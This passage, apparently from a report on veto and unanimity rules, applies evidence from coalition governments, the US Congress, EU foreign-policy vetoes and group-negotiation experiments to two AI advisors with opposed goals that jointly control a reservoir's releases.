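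Whether the contract benefits the flood advisor depends on the number of offers. Over four years, there are more chances to leave the drawdown, and the same contract would reduce the flood advisor's average score from 2.23 to 2.17. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the contract random. The supply advisor always gives up its veto, but a draw at the start binds the flood advisor to do so with a probability of only 52 percent. The drawdown is then as common as it was without a contract, and both advisors' averages rise to 2.32. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the members have a reason to keep making such contracts until the group acts like a single agent with a complete ranking.

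They also list weaknesses in the argument. Members with different beliefs about future offers may not find terms that suit them all, and bargaining may break down. The advisors in the example also, oddly, plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they vote. Wentworth and Lorell reply that this makes sense if a designer or a training process shapes the advisors in advance. That could well describe AI advisors. If training rewarded both for their average scores over many years, they might learn to waive these vetoes without discussing a deal.

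### The replies

The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects the general claim that gaps in a ranking lead to bad results. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he examines the theorems cited for it and finds that none shows that an agent that doesn't act as if maximizing expected utility must risk choosing a strategy worse than another available to it. Thornley has a practical reason to defend such gaps, since he has proposed using them to design AI systems that neither resist nor seek their own shutdown.

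Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) supports Thornley with a rule for choosing among whole plans. At each point, the agent rules out any available plan that is worse than another. It also avoids plans worse than one it could have chosen earlier. It may pick any of the rest, including plans it cannot rank against each other. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even though its ranking has gaps.

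To see how a veto system differs, suppose the old schedule is in force and reaching the forecast-based plan requires a year of deep drawdown while engineers install new gauges. Both advisors prefer the forecast-based plan. Under Petersen's rule, a single agent with the same gaps would begin the drawdown because it can reach something better than the old schedule. But if the advisors vote on one step at a time, the supply advisor vetoes the drawdown because it lowers that advisor's score from 2 to 1.

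Foresight alone doesn't solve the advisors' problem. The supply advisor might accept a year of drawdown to get the forecast-based plan, but once the drawdown is in force, the flood advisor has a reason to veto the second step, because that step would lower its score from 3 to 2. A supply advisor that expects this will refuse to start, so the old schedule stays, although both advisors would prefer the final plan. Petersen's agent doesn't have this problem, because it has no separate member that gains by stopping halfway. In an exchange with Wentworth, Petersen distinguished a group of agents from a single agent with an incomplete ranking, and saw collusion between members as the main initial obstacle to building such an agent out of a group.

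Wentworth objected that Petersen's agent may have gaps in its ranking only until it chooses a plan, and then behave as if the ranking were complete. Petersen replied that an agent willing to pick any of several plans has not come to prefer the one it picks, and might choose differently next time. This matters for Thornley's shutdown proposal, but less for advisors with vetoes. Their gaps persist because each advisor can block a change, so the main question is whether they can commit to not blocking changes.

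### Advisors that can make binding deals

Many AI advisors cannot make such a commitment. If the system starts a new session for each vote and keeps no record of earlier ones, the flood advisor can't be bound by a promise it made last year. An advisor instructed to veto anything that lowers its score can't keep a promise even if it remembers making one. In these cases, Wentworth and Lorell's argument shows only that the advisors are missing out on a gain. Their joint preferences still have gaps, and the system still stays with the default when they disagree.

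An operator can supply the missing commitment, for example by putting the drawdown and the forecast-based plan to a single vote and carrying out both if it passes. Each advisor prefers the package's final result to the old schedule, so both would approve it unless the year of drawdown outweighed that gain.

When deals are binding, even a difference in beliefs can help the advisors agree. Suppose again that a release loses the supply side 2 units and saves the flood side 10 if a flood would otherwise occur. The supply advisor puts the chance of a flood at 0.1 and the flood advisor puts it at 0.4, but each now cares only about its own side. The flood advisor could promise extra storage if the storm misses, which would gain the supply side 3 units and lose the flood side 3. The supply advisor expects to gain 2.7 units on average from this promise, more than the 2 it loses from the release. The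 flood advisor expects to lose 1.8 units from the promise and save 4 from the release, so both approve the release. The deal appeals to the supply advisor partly because it thinks the storm will probably miss. Wentworth and Lorell mention such bets as a possible answer when members' beliefs differ, but this one works only if the operator will enforce the promise after the storm.

Deals also weaken the protection that a veto gives on each decision. Under the two-year contract, the dam has a one in nine chance of moving from the old schedule to a deep drawdown that the supply advisor would otherwise have vetoed. The supply advisor accepts this because its average score rises, but the people who depend on the lake in a particular summer may not think a better average makes up for it. A designer who added the veto to rule out such a summer has to prevent the advisors from trading the veto away,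 and accept that some changes that would raise both advisors' scores will not happen.

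## Do vetoes cause gridlock in real governments?

Vetoes slow reform in real governments, but the clearest evidence comes from coalitions in which every party can actually stop a law. Researchers have looked for the effect in Western European governments, the US Congress and the European Union (EU). In all three, it is hard to tell who can block a change, and even harder to count the changes they have blocked.

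### Coalition governments

Tsebelis (1999), in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, tested his own theory on laws about working time and working conditions. He treated each party in a government as a veto player and expected governments with more parties, or with parties further apart, to pass fewer significant laws. The 15 Western European countries in his sample passed 75 such laws between 1981 and 1991. Governments whose most extreme parties were further apart on a left–right scale passed fewer of them, a statistically significant relationship.

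The sample was small, averaging five laws per country over the decade. When Tsebelis looked at each type of government separately, greater distance went with fewer laws in every type, but the result was significant only for minimal winning cabinets, which would lose their majority in parliament if any one party left.

*Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017) reviews later tests of the theory, which gave mixed results. In 19 rich countries between 1973 and 1990, budgets changed less when veto players were further apart. Becher's *Constraining Ministerial Power* found that in 20 countries from 1973 to 2000, a minister's party affected reforms to unemployment insurance and job protection only when the veto players were close together. In Ireland, however, the distance between veto players had only a marginal effect on the number of significant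 bills between 1949 and 2000. A study of how 17 democracies ratified 52 international labour conventions found no support for the theory.

Angelova and colleagues then ran a much larger test. Their research assistants read more than 1,000 country reports by the Economist Intelligence Unit and more than 200 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. They recorded every concrete change that a national government made to social, labour, economic or tax policy. A single law could count as several measures. A German bill that subsidized jobs for older unemployed people and loosened their employment protection, for example, counted as two. The list had about 5,600 measures from 13 countries over roughly 20 years, an average of 17.7 per country per year.

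The researchers estimated how the yearly number of measures in each country varied with the ideological distance between the governing parties, calculated from election manifestos. They also allowed for recessions, high unemployment and the distance between each government and those of the previous four years. They used the earlier governments' position to represent the status quo, because nobody can place a whole body of existing law on a left–right scale.

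Across all governments, the distance between parties had no detectable effect on the number of measures. One extra unit of distance, on a scale where the average government scored 1.1 and the most divided 4.55, changed the expected number by −0.33 a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.38 to 0.73. Angelova and colleagues found an effect only when they separated minimal winning cabinets from the rest.

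| Change in conditions | Effect on measures per year | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| One more unit between parties, minimal winning cabinets | −1.74 | −2.69 to −0.80 |
| One more unit between parties, other cabinets | +0.48 | −0.71 to 1.67 |
| One more unit between a government and its predecessors | +1.92 | 0.71 to 3.12 |
| Recession | +3.40 | 1.07 to 5.74 |
| Unemployment above 11.6 percent | +3.25 | 0.10 to 6.39 |

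In minimal winning cabinets, increasing the distance between parties from zero to 3.34 units, a very large gap, cut the expected number of measures by 5.6 a year, or about 32 percent of the average. Even at the greatest distance in the data, the model predicted about 14 measures a year, compared with 21 at no distance. Divided governments therefore passed fewer reforms but still passed some, which fits the theory. Counting measures does not test the theory's other prediction, that the changes these governments agree on will be small.

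### Who can actually block a law

The exception for minimal winning cabinets makes sense because only these cabinets need the votes of every governing party, and no other party's, to pass a law. Suppose a parliament has 100 seats. If two parties with 30 and 25 seats govern together, each needs the other, and together they can pass any law. If a third party with 10 seats joins them, the first two can still pass laws without it. If the two governing parties have only 30 and 15 seats, they need at least six votes from the opposition.

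Tsebelis had argued that the other cases should work much the same way, because overruling a coalition partner is politically damaging and minority governments usually sit near the centre and can choose among allies. Critics replied that a small surplus party has little to gain by resigning, so its threats have little influence. Angelova and colleagues also cite a study by Curini and Zucchini, in which the theory performed considerably better when the veto players included opposition parties that supported a minority government. The lack of an effect across all governments may therefore reflect mistakes about who held a veto. But researchers could use this explanation to excuse almost any failed prediction, unless they identify the veto players before looking at the results.

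A strict unanimity rule removes this ambiguity. Every AI advisor must approve, and their joint approval is enough to act, as in a minimal winning cabinet. The estimate of −1.74 is therefore more relevant here than the near-zero average. But the comparison holds only if the rule is applied as written. An advisor that the operator can overrule is more like a surplus party, and the system is more like a minority government if a reservoir's releases also need a regulator's consent.

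There are two reasons to treat this estimate with some caution. Minimal winning cabinets include single-party majorities, which have one veto player and therefore a distance of zero, so part of the effect may come from the difference between governing alone and governing in a coalition. The result also depends on splitting the sample. Tsebelis had found the same pattern in a smaller sample, but the two samples overlap in countries and years, so they do not provide fully independent evidence.

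### Crisis as a rival explanation

Economists explain reform differently, arguing that governments act when conditions become bad enough. Angelova and colleagues found strong support for this explanation. In a year when the economy shrank, governments introduced about 3.4 more measures than they otherwise would have. In a minimal winning cabinet, the parties would have to be roughly two units further apart to cancel out that increase. The estimated effect of high unemployment was similar but much more uncertain.

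Crises and vetoes can both matter, because a crisis increases the demand for change while vetoes obstruct it. Angelova and colleagues warn against choosing one explanation over the other. But the veto variables add little to the fit. A model with crises and changes of government scored 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, and adding the distance between parties and its interaction with cabinet type raised the score to 0.31. A designer trying to predict how often a government would act would learn more from the economy and the last election than from the coalition's divisions.

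### Gridlock in the US Congress

Counting reforms doesn't show whether a government blocks many demands or faces few. Binder (2014), in *Polarized We Govern?*, therefore calculates the share of demands that fail. In the United States, a bill normally needs the approval of the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president. A minority of senators can also hold up most bills by filibuster, which means prolonging debate that only a vote of 60 of the 100 senators can end.

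Binder's list of demands comes from the *New York Times*. She went through its unsigned editorials from 1947 to 2012 and noted every issue that called for legislation. An issue counted as salient if the paper ran four or more editorials on it during a two-year Congress. She then used news reports and congressional documents to find out whether Congress and the president had acted on it:

gridlock = salient issues left unresolved / all salient issues.

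By Binder's measure, gridlock reached 71 percent in the Congress of 2011–12, which tied with the Congress of 1999–2000 for the worst record since the Second World War. It averaged 40 percent in periods when one party controlled both chambers and the presidency.

Binder found that gridlock rose as the parties moved apart and as the views of the House and Senate diverged. The second result is close to what veto-player theory would predict, since both chambers must approve a bill. It holds even when one party controls both chambers. Divided party control had a weaker effect that narrowly missed statistical significance, largely because of 2003–04, when Republicans controlled the House, Senate and presidency and 60 percent of salient issues still failed. Binder suspects that Democrats' use of the filibuster was part of the reason. As with European minority governments, parties not formally in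 charge could also block laws.

Her data also show that a crisis can produce agreement on the issues it raises while doing little for the rest of the agenda. In 2001–02, Congress dealt with all eight of the salient issues that arose directly from the attacks of September 11, but it deadlocked on just under half of the remaining 27.

The most basic objection to this measure is to its denominator. The political scientist David Mayhew doubted that anyone could define the set of laws a Congress ought to have passed, and he originally counted only landmark laws. By his count, divided control made little difference. An editorial board's list also reflects that board's opinions. If most legislators and voters are content with the current law on some subject, the measure will still count that subject as gridlock if four editorials demand a new law. Binder herself notes that legislators disagree about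 which conditions are problems. It is partly reassuring that her measure ranks Lyndon Johnson's Congress of the mid-1960s as the most productive of the period, as historians do.

Unresolved issues also tend to come back. If Congress fails to reform immigration law, the subject remains for the next set of editorials, so one lasting disagreement can count as a failure several times. The number of salient issues jumped after 2000, and Binder checked whether changes in the newspaper or in her search methods could explain the increase. The *Times* was still publishing about the same number of editorials a day, and removing those that had appeared only in regional editions took just three issues off the salient or general list. She concluded that the agenda itself had grown.

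Other choices make the 71 percent score too low, as Binder acknowledges. She counted a 2012 highway law as a success although it lasted two years instead of the usual six and left funding unresolved. She also counted a 2011 deficit deal as a success, although it relied on a special committee that later failed. Her data end in 2012, so they cannot show whether that Congress was an exceptional low or the start of a new normal.

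### Unanimity in the European Union

The EU is the closest large-scale case of a formal unanimity rule. It passes about 80 percent of its laws by qualified majority, which requires 55 percent of member states representing 65 percent of the population. But foreign policy, defence, the admission of new members, treaty changes and parts of the budget need the agreement of all 27 governments.

By March 2026, the political scientist Michal Ovádek had counted 48 vetoes, 21 of them by Hungary and 7 by Poland, according to *The unanimity trap* (Heinz and Batista Cabanas, 2026). The figure probably comes from the running tracker on his website, *euverse*. He compiles the tracker by hand from the public record, and it covers the years since 2010. A year before the March 2026 count, he had counted 18 Hungarian vetoes, half of them since October 2023 (Ovádek, 2025).

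The remaining 27 vetoes average about one per member state over 16 years. Giving 27 governments a veto does not, by itself, produce constant open vetoes. Much of the visible obstruction came from a single government whose position on Russia and Ukraine was far from the others'. This fits veto-player theory, in which the number of players matters less than the position of the most extreme one.

Such counts miss a lot. Ovádek calls the recorded vetoes the peak of an iceberg, because a threat is often enough to win a concession or the release of funds that the EU would otherwise have withheld. Szép (2023), in *Making EU Foreign Policy More Effective*, cites a report for the European Parliament that found at least 30 vetoes on foreign and security policy between 2016 and 2022, and adds that researchers who use public sources can miss informal vetoes. Voting records also miss blocked proposals.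 According to Haege, in *Gridlock in EU Council Negotiations*, the Council, where ministers of the member states meet, takes formal votes only when it is sure of a positive outcome. He is tracing the internal documents on every legislative proposal since 2004 to find the ones that stalled, but this method cannot find proposals that officials never wrote because they expected a veto.

Counts can also exaggerate the harm, because some vetoes cause only a delay. Fiott and Tercovich (2023), in *Qualified majority voting in EU foreign policy*, used documents, a workshop and 20 interviews to examine four decisions:

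- In 2021, one government blocked a statement criticizing China over Hong Kong. The EU's restrictions on exports of security equipment to Hong Kong continued.
- In 2020, a dispute over whether to impose sanctions on Turkey at the same time held up sanctions on Belarus. The EU adopted them after a short delay.
- In 2008, the EU sent a civilian mission to Kosovo although five members did not recognize its independence. An abstention in place of a veto let the mission go ahead, but divisions among the members put further strain on its resources.
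- Between February and October 2022, all members agreed to eight packages of sanctions on Russia. Fiott and Tercovich judge that unanimity made this response faster and more united.

Fiott and Tercovich conclude that neither unanimity nor majority voting is better in every case. The Russian sanctions are weak evidence that unanimity speeds up decisions, because the governments already largely agreed about the invasion. They acknowledge that the benefit depends on nobody using the veto or being likely to. Their estimates of what majority voting would have achieved are also judgments about events that never happened.

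Governments often don't veto decisions they would prefer to block. *The prohibition on veto use*, an Oxford thesis on EU sanctions, argues that this is because they expect other governments to retaliate. In December 2025, Hungary and its allies declined to veto two major decisions, one of which made an asset freeze long-term. Previously, the freeze would lapse unless governments unanimously renewed it every six months, so a veto would have ended an existing policy instead of preserving it. IEP Bocconi's *The European Council That Quietly Ended the Era of the National Veto* suggested that these decisions could be the beginning of the end of unanimity in foreign policy, but three months later Hungary vetoed a €90 billion loan to Ukraine.

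### After Orbán

Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, lost power in an election in April 2026 after 16 years in office. Benton (2026), in *Is the EU ready to drop unanimous voting*, asked whether the problem had been Orbán or the unanimity rule. The evidence partly supports both explanations. His government cast 44 percent of the recorded vetoes, so his departure could make open vetoes much rarer. But the rule that gave him his influence remains, and any future government can use it the same way.

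*11 EU countries demand end to 'obstructive' vetoes on foreign policy* (Euronews, 1 September 2026) reported a letter from eleven governments to the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas. *11 EU members push to curb foreign policy vetoes* (Nuttall, 2026) lists the signatories as Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Romania, Spain and Sweden. The eleven still want consensus where possible, but they asked governments to abstain more often, to stop tying foreign policy to unrelated disputes and to give well-founded reasons for blocking a decision. They also asked the EU to explore treaty provisions that would allow more majority voting.

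The request about unrelated disputes arose because Hungary had recently blocked the Ukraine loan over a quarrel about an oil pipeline. Researchers interviewed by Heinz and Batista Cabanas also describe governments using vetoes to obtain frozen EU funds or impress voters before an election. In the Centre for European Reform's *Hungary plays the spoiler in Europe, as Orban seeks votes at home* (2026), the analyst Zselyke Csaky called Orbán's veto a bargaining chip and linked its use that winter to his party's poor prospects. A veto used this way is weak evidence that the government objects to the proposal itself.

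Support for majority voting seems to have grown. Fiott and Tercovich cite a survey of governments' positions in 2019, when six favoured it in foreign policy and ten opposed it. They also list Austria among the smaller states that feared losing influence, yet Austria signed the 2026 letter. But the signatories agreed to explore a change, not to support one, and none of the Baltic states signed. Dropping unanimity also requires unanimity, as Human Rights Watch points out in *Hungary's Orban is gone, now the EU unanimity rule should go too* (2026). The rule therefore stays as long as one government prefers to keep it, which in veto-player theory means that it is in its own unanimity core.

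### Protection for small states

Small states have traditionally valued the veto because it prevents the largest members from deciding for them. Majority voting protects them less, because blocking a decision takes at least four countries with more than 35 percent of the EU's population, which a few small states cannot reach by themselves. A government could then be bound by sanctions that hurt its economy more than anyone else's. Its parliament would have had no effective say, and the government might enforce the sanctions half-heartedly. In 2020 Charles Michel, then president of the European Council, conceded that unanimity slows and sometimes prevents decisions, but said that it also creates a lasting commitment to what the members agree.

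Defenders of majority voting reply that large states could not take over, because at least 15 of the 27 members, each counted equally, would have to support a decision. Josep Borrell, Kallas's predecessor, argued that governments have little reason to compromise when they can block everything and sometimes receive compensation for it, and that knowing a majority can decide gives them more reason to build alliances and seek a compromise. A veto also makes a small state a more attractive target for foreign pressure, since an outside power has to win over only one member to stop the EU from acting. Fiott and Tercovich regard protection against such influence as one of the main benefits of majority voting.

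The case for the EU veto is strongest when a decision would seriously harm one country, and weakest when inaction would. A small state that fears a hostile neighbour can block sanctions it dislikes, but it cannot use its veto to obtain sanctions it needs. If another member blocks them, the unanimity rule leaves it exposed. A small state therefore gains less from unanimity if it has more to fear from EU inaction than from EU action.

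### What carries over to AI advisors

Two AI advisors under a strict unanimity rule resemble a minimal winning coalition, so a designer should expect fewer changes as the advisors' goals move apart. The one-third reduction in reforms does not apply to the advisors, because that figure depends on a scale built from party manifestos and on governments that handle many policies at once and can trade one for another. Advisors that vote on a single release rate have much less to trade.

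Some causes of gridlock in governments would not affect AI advisors. Governments introduced about 20 percent fewer measures in election years in the data of Angelova and colleagues, and AI advisors have no elections to win. An advisor that judges each release separately also cannot hold one up to win a concession on something else, though this advantage would shrink if the designer let the advisors bargain over packages.

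But AI advisors may also lack the pressures that lead governments to hold back. A government that vetoes too often risks isolation, retaliation and the loss of funds. Even Hungary, the most frequent objector, sometimes let through decisions it could have stopped. A supply advisor with a fixed instruction to reject anything that lowers the lake faces no such penalties, even if it rejects a hundred proposals in a row. The average EU member's one veto in 16 years is therefore a poor guide to how such an advisor would behave.

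Elections also replace veto players. Governments introduce more reforms when they differ more from their predecessors, and Hungary's voters removed a government that the rest of the EU could not remove. An AI advisor's instructions stay the same until somebody rewrites them. An operator could do that in minutes, but the veto protects nobody if the operator does it whenever the advisor objects. Fixed instructions can also prevent a crisis from producing agreement, as it usually does. A storm forecast will lead the advisors to agree only if their instructions allow them to change which release they prefer. An advisor whose instructions set a maximum release rate will enforce that maximum even in a flood.

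The operator of an AI system can measure gridlock better than Binder or Ovádek could, because the system can log every proposal, objection and amendment. The share of proposals that fail would be easy to calculate, although the proposals would still reflect the operator's view of what needs changing. The log would also miss actions that an AI planner had learned not to propose because the advisors always rejected them. To find those, the operator could give the same lake levels and forecasts to a second planner that has never seen the advisors' votes, and compare the two planners' proposals.

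## Does having to agree produce better solutions or only delay?

Governments often get past a veto by giving way on one policy in return for another. Records of real laws cannot show how good these deals are, because nobody knows exactly what each policy was worth to each side. Experimenters can avoid this problem by setting the values themselves and paying people according to the result. In their studies, people who must all agree sometimes find better deals than people who can outvote one another, but they tend to take longer to settle.

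### A trade between two advisors

Suppose the reservoir's operator must decide how much of the lake to keep empty over the winter and how early to start refilling it in spring. The flood advisor prefers more empty space and a late refill, and the supply advisor prefers less empty space and an early refill. For the flood advisor, getting the winter space it prefers is worth 10 points and getting the refill date it prefers is worth 4. For the supply advisor, winter space is worth 4 points and the refill date is worth 10.

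If they meet halfway on both questions, each gets 5 points from one and 2 from the other, or 7 in all. If the flood advisor gets its way on winter space and the supply advisor on the refill date, each gets 10. Let *x* be how far the flood advisor gets its way on winter space, from 0 to 1, and let *y* be the same for the refill date. Then:

flood advisor's points = 10*x* + 4*y*

supply advisor's points = 4(1 − *x*) + 10(1 − *y*)

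combined points = 14 + 6(*x* − *y*)

The combined points are 14 whenever *x* and *y* are equal, whether the advisors split both questions or one advisor wins both. They reach 20 only when each advisor wins the question it cares about more, and only that trade counts as an integrative agreement.

The advisors might also settle for a minimal common denominator, meaning whatever neither disputes, such as replacing a faulty gauge, and leave both questions open. Or they might reach no deal, and the default would stand. An operator who counted only joint approvals would rate the trade, the halfway split and the new gauge as equal successes.

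A veto can lead the advisors to make the trade. A flood advisor with full control of the plan would decide both questions in its own favor and leave the supply advisor with nothing. If it needs the supply advisor's approval, it has to offer something, and its best concession is the refill date, where it loses 4 points and the supply advisor gains 10.

### Experiments in which unanimity helped

*Group negotiation* (Thompson, Mannix and Bazerman, 1988) compared small groups that negotiated under majority rule with groups that needed unanimous agreement. The groups that needed unanimity were more likely to combine their members' interests and achieved better outcomes for the group as a whole. Majority-rule groups that followed an explicit agenda divided resources more unequally than the other groups and more often formed coalitions against one member.

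In a second experiment, Mannix, Thompson and Bazerman (*Negotiation in small groups*, 1989) had groups of three negotiate over three issues, each with five possible settlements. Groups that discussed all the issues as a package were more likely to reach mutually beneficial agreements than groups that took them one at a time. The voting rule mattered mainly when groups took the issues one at a time. Those groups reached worse agreements under majority rule than under unanimity, and worse than the package groups reached under either rule.

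A likely reason is that, under majority rule, two people can settle the first issue at the third person's expense. The group can then no longer use that issue in a trade over later ones. Under unanimity, the third person can withhold approval until the others offer something in return. However, the evidence on agendas is mixed. Thompson and colleagues predicted that an explicit agenda would lower group profits but found no support for this.

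These results apply only indirectly to two advisors, because a pair has no majority coalition for a veto to prevent. The realistic alternative to giving both advisors a veto is a single decider, which neither experiment tested. The experiments do suggest that people look harder for trades when they cannot bypass anyone. A pair may also be a good setting for finding such trades. In *Is bigger better?* (2011), an experiment with 182 participants, pairs reached better economic results than groups of four, although the groups shared more information about their priorities.

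### Package deals

At the reservoir, whether the advisors vote on the two settings separately or together can decide whether the trade is possible. If the current plan is halfway on both winter space and the refill date, changing either one alone takes points from one advisor, which then vetoes the change. Only a proposal that changes both at once gives each advisor 3 more points. An operator who submits each setting for separate approval therefore rules out the trade, unless the advisors can make binding promises about the next vote.

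Someone also has to know which question matters more to each side. An advisor has a reason to hide this, because admitting that it cares little about winter space would weaken its claim to be paid for giving way. Offers that cover several issues can reveal priorities without a confession. The flood advisor might offer a choice between two packages, each worth 10 points to itself:

- It gets its way on winter space and gives up the refill date.
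- It gets its way on the refill date and gets 60 percent of what it wants on winter space.

The first package is worth 10 points to the supply advisor and the second only 1.6, so the advisor's choice shows what it prioritizes.

Yao, Brett and colleagues (2024) combined the results of earlier negotiation studies and found that frequent multi-issue offers predicted higher joint gains, even after allowing for how much information the negotiators shared. In a separate study, senior managers who had little trust in the other side made such offers more often than those who had more. This is encouraging for opposed advisors, which have good reason to distrust each other's statements. The managers who learned the most from the offers considered the issues together instead of separately, so an advisor that scores each part of an offer in isolation might miss what the offer reveals.

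A package that benefits everyone can still fail if one party expects to do better after a veto. In *Reciprocity and Resistance to Comprehensive Reform*, Fischbacher and Schudy (2010) had groups of three vote on three bills. Each bill gave one member 6 points and took 2 from each of the others, so passing all three gave everyone 2 points. The package needed unanimous approval, and if anyone vetoed it, the group voted on the bills one by one under majority rule. Two members could then pass only their own bills, gaining 4 points each while the third lost 4.

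Standard theory predicts that the package will pass, because purely selfish members have no reason to keep a promise in the second stage. The package failed 64 percent of the time when members could see one another's second-stage votes, and 48 percent when they could not. With visible votes, the member whose bill came first was the most likely to veto, doing so about 20 percent of the time in early rounds and about 70 percent in late ones. The rate rose as these members learned that others would support their bill in the hope of a favour in return. On average, vetoing earned them 1.5 points more than the package would have.

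The same thing could happen at the reservoir if a failed vote passes the decision to an operator who usually sides with the flood advisor. The flood advisor would then compare each package with what it expects from the operator, and could veto a trade that is better for both advisors than the current plan.

### Concern for the other side

Unanimity also works better when people care about more than their own result. Beersma and De Dreu (1999), in *Negotiation processes and outcomes in prosocially and egoistically motivated groups*, rewarded some three-person groups for their members' individual results and others for the team's result. The groups with team incentives reached more integrative agreements and fewer impasses, and they reported more trust and more problem solving.

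In *Integrative and distributive negotiation in small groups* (Beersma and De Dreu, 2002), the same researchers varied the members' motives, the voting rule and the alignment of interests. Groups in which two members had compatible interests and outnumbered the third reached lower joint outcomes than groups without such a pair. The difference was largest when members were selfish and had to agree unanimously. An outnumbered member gains little from what the other two want, so a selfish one has little reason to approve it, and the unanimity rule lets that member block it.

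Ten Velden, Beersma and De Dreu (2007), in *Majority and Minority Influence in Group Negotiation*, gave the majority and the minority separate motives in 97 three-person groups. Under unanimity, minority members blocked decisions and harmed the group only when they were self-interested. Under majority rule, self-interested majorities joined forces at the minority's expense.

Opposed advisors resemble the selfish participants because each usually scores a proposal only by its own goal. With two advisors, neither can be outnumbered, so one of the conditions under which unanimity did worst is absent. Adding a third advisor may bring that condition back. If two advisors want larger releases and the third does not, the third is in the position of the selfish minority in these experiments.

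Making an advisor more accommodating is not enough to produce good trades. *Influence of social motives on integrative negotiation* (2000) combined 28 studies and found that negotiators who cared about the other side solved more problems and achieved higher joint outcomes than selfish ones, but only when their resistance to yielding was high or unknown. People who yield easily can settle before they have looked for anything better. If the supply advisor immediately accepts a halfway split on both questions, the two advisors lose the 6 extra points the trade would have given them. De Dreu (2014) likewise attributes integrative agreements to concern for one's own interests combined with respect for the other side. He adds that finding these agreements takes mental effort and is easier without pressure, but an operator cannot remove the pressure a few hours before a storm.

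### Settling for the least

Unanimity can also move a group towards what its least willing member will accept. In *Restraining free-riders*, Sauermann and Glassmann (2014) had groups of three decide how much of a 20-point budget to contribute to a project shared with three other groups. Every point contributed returned half a point to each of the four groups. Together, the groups earned the most if they all contributed everything, but each could earn more by keeping its own points. Members of the same group earned the same amount, so they had no reason to argue over how to divide the earnings.

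Groups that decided unanimously contributed 10.4 points on average and needed 5.7 ballots to reach a decision, compared with 12.8 points and 1.7 ballots under majority rule. The difference in contributions was only weakly significant, and only after Sauermann and Glassmann excluded the last three of the 15 rounds, when contributions fell sharply under every rule. Under majority rule, only the middle member's first vote significantly influenced the group's decision. Under unanimity, the member who wanted to contribute least also had a significant influence, and a larger one than the member who wanted to contribute most.

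Sauermann and Glassmann attribute this to stubbornness, citing personality research in which uncooperative people also tend to be less flexible. The compromise leaned towards the least cooperative member, although the middle member still had more influence. When two AI advisors must name the same release rate, their agreement could likewise drift towards the position of whichever one repeats itself more persistently. A designer could measure this by comparing each advisor's first proposal with the final agreement over many decisions.

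Discussion does not always resolve disagreement. Zhang and Casari (2009), in *How groups reach agreement in risky choices*, asked groups to choose unanimously between lotteries after exchanging written messages. About a third of the groups still disagreed after the discussion, even though they would earn nothing if they failed to agree in two further attempts.

### The cost of holding out

The clearest evidence that unanimity causes delay comes from bargaining over shares of money. In Miller and Vanberg's *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, groups of three proposed and voted on ways to divide £20, which shrank by 10 percent after every failed round. In the first round, 87 percent of proposals passed under majority rule, compared with 70 percent under unanimity.

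Part of the gap came from tougher voting. People rejected 64 percent of offers that were just high enough to accept in theory under unanimity, compared with 48 percent under majority rule. Miller and Vanberg's explanation is that people with a veto know the next proposal must include them, while people who refuse an offer under majority rule may get nothing from the next one. Buchanan and Tullock predicted this kind of holding out.

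The veto did protect people. Almost every proposal under unanimity gave each member at least 30 percent of the money, while most of the later proposals under majority rule gave one member nothing. Delay also wasted little money in this experiment. If 30 percent of first proposals fail under unanimity and each failure destroys a tenth of the money, the average loss is 3 percent, compared with 1.3 percent under majority rule. The loss would be far larger if a delay let a storm arrive before anyone acted.

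Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, repeated the experiment with groups of three and seven and halved the money after each failed proposal. Unanimity again caused more delay. In the small groups, 74 percent of first proposals passed under unanimity, compared with 88 percent under majority rule. But after accounting for the offers people received, they found no general tendency for individuals to reject proposals more often under unanimity. Much of the delay seems to come from needing more people to say yes. This matters less with two advisors, because if one of them makes the proposal, only the other has to approve it.

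The delay also occurs when offers and votes have no fixed order. In *Voting rules in multilateral bargaining*, Tremewan and Vanberg (2018) let 105 people make, change and accept offers at any moment while the money shrank every ten seconds. Groups that needed unanimity still took longer to agree than groups that did not.

Hidden information gives people another reason to hold out. *Legislative bargaining with private information* (Piazolo and Vanberg, 2025) models a proposer who must win votes without knowing how well each voter would do if bargaining failed. Under unanimity, a voter gains from appearing hard to please, because the proposer will have to make a better offer next time.

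At the reservoir, the supply advisor might need either 2 or 5 units of later storage before a release is worth accepting, and only it knows which. If the flood advisor offers 3, a supply advisor that needs 2 gains 1 unit by accepting. If the supply advisor refuses, the flood advisor may conclude that it needs 5 and offer that, for a gain of 3. Bluffing therefore gains more on average than accepting, unless the chance that the storm arrives before the second offer is above two-thirds. An operator who knows the supply advisor's exact objective could remove the incentive to bluff by telling the flood advisor the true figure.

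Piazolo and Vanberg tested the theory on people and found signs of this behaviour under unanimity, where groups reached agreement less often than under majority rule. The results for majority rule only partly matched the theory.

### When waiting is worthwhile

In those experiments, delay could only destroy value. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2023) studied situations in which delay could also increase it. Their 288 participants bargained in groups of three over an initial $24. If a group did not agree, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending with nothing for anyone. Otherwise, it continued with a budget that was equally likely to be $24 or a larger amount ($48 in some sessions and $96 in others).

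If *W* is the average value of holding out for $48, then:

*W* = 0.8 × (0.5 × 48 + 0.5 × *W*), which gives *W* = $32.

Waiting is therefore better for the group than taking $24 now. Under unanimity, each member can expect a third of the money either way, about $10.67 from waiting or $8 from settling. Under majority rule, two members can split the $24 and take $12 each. If they wait, they risk being left out of the later deal, so they may prefer to settle even though the group gets less.

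The table shows how often groups facing the small budget put off an agreement.

| Larger budget | Majority, predicted | Majority, observed | Unanimity, predicted | Unanimity, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $48 | 0% | 54% | 100% | 80% |
| $96 | 100% | 73% | 100% | 95% |

Unanimity led to more waiting in both cases, and the votes suggest that people saw something to gain by waiting and were not just stubborn. In the $48 sessions, voters under unanimity rejected 43 percent of proposals to divide the small budget equally, compared with 4 percent under majority rule. When Agranov and colleagues fixed the budget at $24, so that there was nothing to wait for, equal splits nearly always passed under both rules. Even in those sessions, though, 26 percent of all proposals failed under unanimity, compared with 8 percent under majority rule.

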